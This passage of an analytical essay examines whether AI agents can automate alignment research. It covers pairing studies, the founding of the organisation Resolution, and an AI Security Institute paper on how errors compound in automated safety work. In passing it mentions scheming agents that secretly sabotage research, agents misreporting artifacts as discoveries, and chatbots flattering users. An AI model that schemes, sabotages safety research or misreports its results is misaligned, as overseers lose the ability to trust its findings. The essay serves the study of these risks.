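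| Arrangement | Average quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Share of solutions in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

Adding a second person with different training raised quality by 0.24 without AI but by only 0.02 with it, although the estimates are imprecise enough that the real benefit with AI could be larger. The AI seems to have supplied some of what the second person would have known. When people worked alone without AI, researchers proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI.

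Pairs kept two advantages that matter for research. Pairs with AI produced a top-10% solution about twice as often as individuals with AI, though the difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Pairs without AI were best at recognising their own best idea, choosing it from their five candidates about half the time, compared with about 37% for people using AI, alone or in pairs. The researchers suggest that colleagues argue with each other, whereas chatbots tend to affirm what their users say.

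The experiment resembles the theorist's half of alignment research more than the engineer's, because participants wrote proposals and didn't have to build anything. The judges may have been impressed by detail, since people working alone with AI wrote more than twice as much as those without it. GPT-4 was also far weaker than the agents of 2026.

The invented example used earlier for pairs gives an idea of how good an agent would have to be. A theorist's ideas were right 40% of the time, and a pair that tested them with the engineer's skill succeeded on 32% of projects. Two theorists working separately, each with an agent that makes a share s of their experiments sound, would expect

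2 × 0.4 × s

successes. That beats the pair once s passes 40%, only slightly above the 30% the theorist managed alone. But an engineer can use agents too. If they let the pair finish two projects in the time of one, with experiments as sound as before, the pair would expect 0.64 successes and s would have to pass 80%. So the question is whether agents do more to make a theorist's experiments sound or to make an engineer fast. Epoch's results suggest that, for now, soundness is the harder of the two.

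### Resolution's bet on theorists, engineers and agents

Resolution, the largest organisation planned around this combination, is betting that it needs all three. Researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus launched it in June 2026 as Sequent, but it changed its name two weeks later because a new formal-verification company was already using that one. The founders, who include Geoffrey Irving, Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, want it to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Of this, $108 million is unconditional, which is about 43 times Timaeus's budget for 2025, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power.

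According to Resolution, none of the existing non-profits that work on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. That includes Timaeus, where several of Resolution's founders worked. The founders think automation can help, but that it needs more investment in engineering than a small non-profit can easily make.

They also argue that theory makes it safer to automate research. An agent can produce results much faster than people can check them, so the organisation needs ways to screen out false progress. One filter is an experiment, and another is a theory that predicts the result or a proof that it should hold. Resolution writes that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but it also says that its own proofs will concern simplified cases and will always need testing.

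A second filter is worth having mainly if it makes different mistakes from the first, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose agents produce 1,000 apparent results, of which ten are real. An experiment passes 80% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones, which leaves 8 real results among 107. If a theoretical check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 6 real results and 10 false ones pass both, so the share that is real rises from 7% to 39%. But if half of the false results that passed the experiment also pass the theoretical check, perhaps because both rest on the same wrong assumption, about 50 false results remain and the real share is only 11%.

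Resolution plans a federated structure. A handful of research directors will each run an area with their own staff and culture, and will report to Irving. This is meant to keep the focus of a small team while letting theories fill one another's gaps, which means that much of the planned pairing is between theorists. Singular learning theory, for example, might show when in training to intervene but not what behaviour to aim for. Debate might supply the aim, but its guarantees apply to perfect play, and someone has to find out whether ordinary training comes close to it. Groups in separate organisations might exchange ideas like these every six months, which is too slow if superintelligence is only a few years away.

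Resolution is recruiting theorists as research scientists, and experimenters and engineers as either research scientists or research engineers. Because it is still recruiting engineers, it probably does not expect agents to replace them soon, though it may simply need them to build its automation. It expects its early automation to be mundane, such as writing better instructions for coding agents and using one company's model to check the work of another's. It does not plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, and concedes that this may reduce opportunities for newcomers.

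It is too early to judge the results. Because the reward-model study by Wang, Donoway and Murfet came out three months after the launch, much of the work behind it probably began at Timaeus.

### The warning in "Automated alignment is harder than you think"

A month before the launch, two of Resolution's founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, had helped write one of the most detailed arguments that a plan like theirs could go wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to decide whether the next generation is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even honest agents could persuade everyone that a dangerous system is safe. They set aside the obvious danger that the agents are scheming, meaning that they secretly pursue a goal of their own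 and sabotage the research.

Bowkis and colleagues start their argument with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about alignment. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to powerful AI. If people judge this badly, training agents on human approval will teach the agents to make mistakes that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that nobody would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested might see the filename.

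Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each double the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, and the chance would be about 33%. The 0.1% estimate would then be badly wrong even if each paper were correct given its assumptions. Agents make this error more likely because copies of one model share the same weights and training, and because they can produce far more papers than anyone can compare.

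Most sciences eventually correct such errors, when later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance, because they might discover the error only after someone has deployed the system. Agents would therefore have to do these tasks well the first time. One approach is to train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but confirming that it has requires being able to judge the harder task. The other is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, as in debate. Existing methods for this don't deal well with evidence whose errors are linked.

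Resolution responded to this in its launch post and mostly agreed. It says it is not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AIs aren't scheming, and that some mistakes will be very hard to catch wherever the work depends on research judgement. Its defence is the second filter and a range of research areas, so that people in one area may notice an obstacle that people in another have missed. It also plans to study how automation could fail while trying to make it succeed.

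This is a reasonable plan, but only a partial reply. A program that checks proofs will catch an invalid step, whichever agent wrote it. It can't check whether the theorem's assumptions fit a real network, which is the kind of judgement Bowkis and colleagues are worried about. If the same agent chooses the assumptions and designs the experiment, both could easily fail together. A theorist and an engineer trained in different fields are less likely to share a blind spot. This is a reason to keep both people even if the agents are good at their jobs and neither person writes any code.

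The warning rests on argument, and nobody has yet shown that people miss more errors in agents' alignment research than in other people's. Bowkis and colleagues say that many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch. They are also concerned with the final decision to deploy a very powerful system. A theorist who uses an agent to test a prediction on a small network faces much less risk from missed errors, particularly where the right answer is known, as with Simplex's three-state processes or the deep linear networks that Lau and colleagues used.

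### Whether agents replace the theorist too

Models now prove major theorems, so the theorist's job is no safer in principle than the engineer's. Resolution cites the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be the same distance apart, which AI recently disproved. Epoch's scores suggest that a model can be ahead in mathematics and behind in engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index when it came out but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software engineering index.

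In alignment, though, the main difficulty has often been finding a precise statement to prove, as it was for Aaronson. If an agent can prove almost anything a theorist writes down, knowing what to write down becomes more valuable. Resolution likewise says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models do not yet judge them as well as the best researchers do.

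TasteVal offers some evidence on new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. But the human experts' submissions had no new components either; 72% combined published methods, and only 8% changed one substantially. Forty hours of processor time on a problem with a clear score may be a poor setting for invention. The study also assigned everyone the problem, so it can't show whether a model would have picked one worth solving. Epoch has a broader test of whether AI can automate AI research, and Owen's early answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) is that it can't yet.

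Agents can also stand in for the theorist. An engineer can ask a model to explain singular learning theory, derive a missing term or check whether a definition makes sense, much as Procter & Gamble's commercial staff used GPT-4 to fill in technical knowledge. Ji, Wang and Sun learned the theory from published papers, and a model would presumably make this quicker for the next group. If so, agents weaken the case for pairing by supplying some of both the engineer's and the theorist's skills, and they make it easier for one person to become the dual-skilled researcher employers have struggled to find. That person would still have to notice when an agent reports the effect of a low output limit as a discovery.
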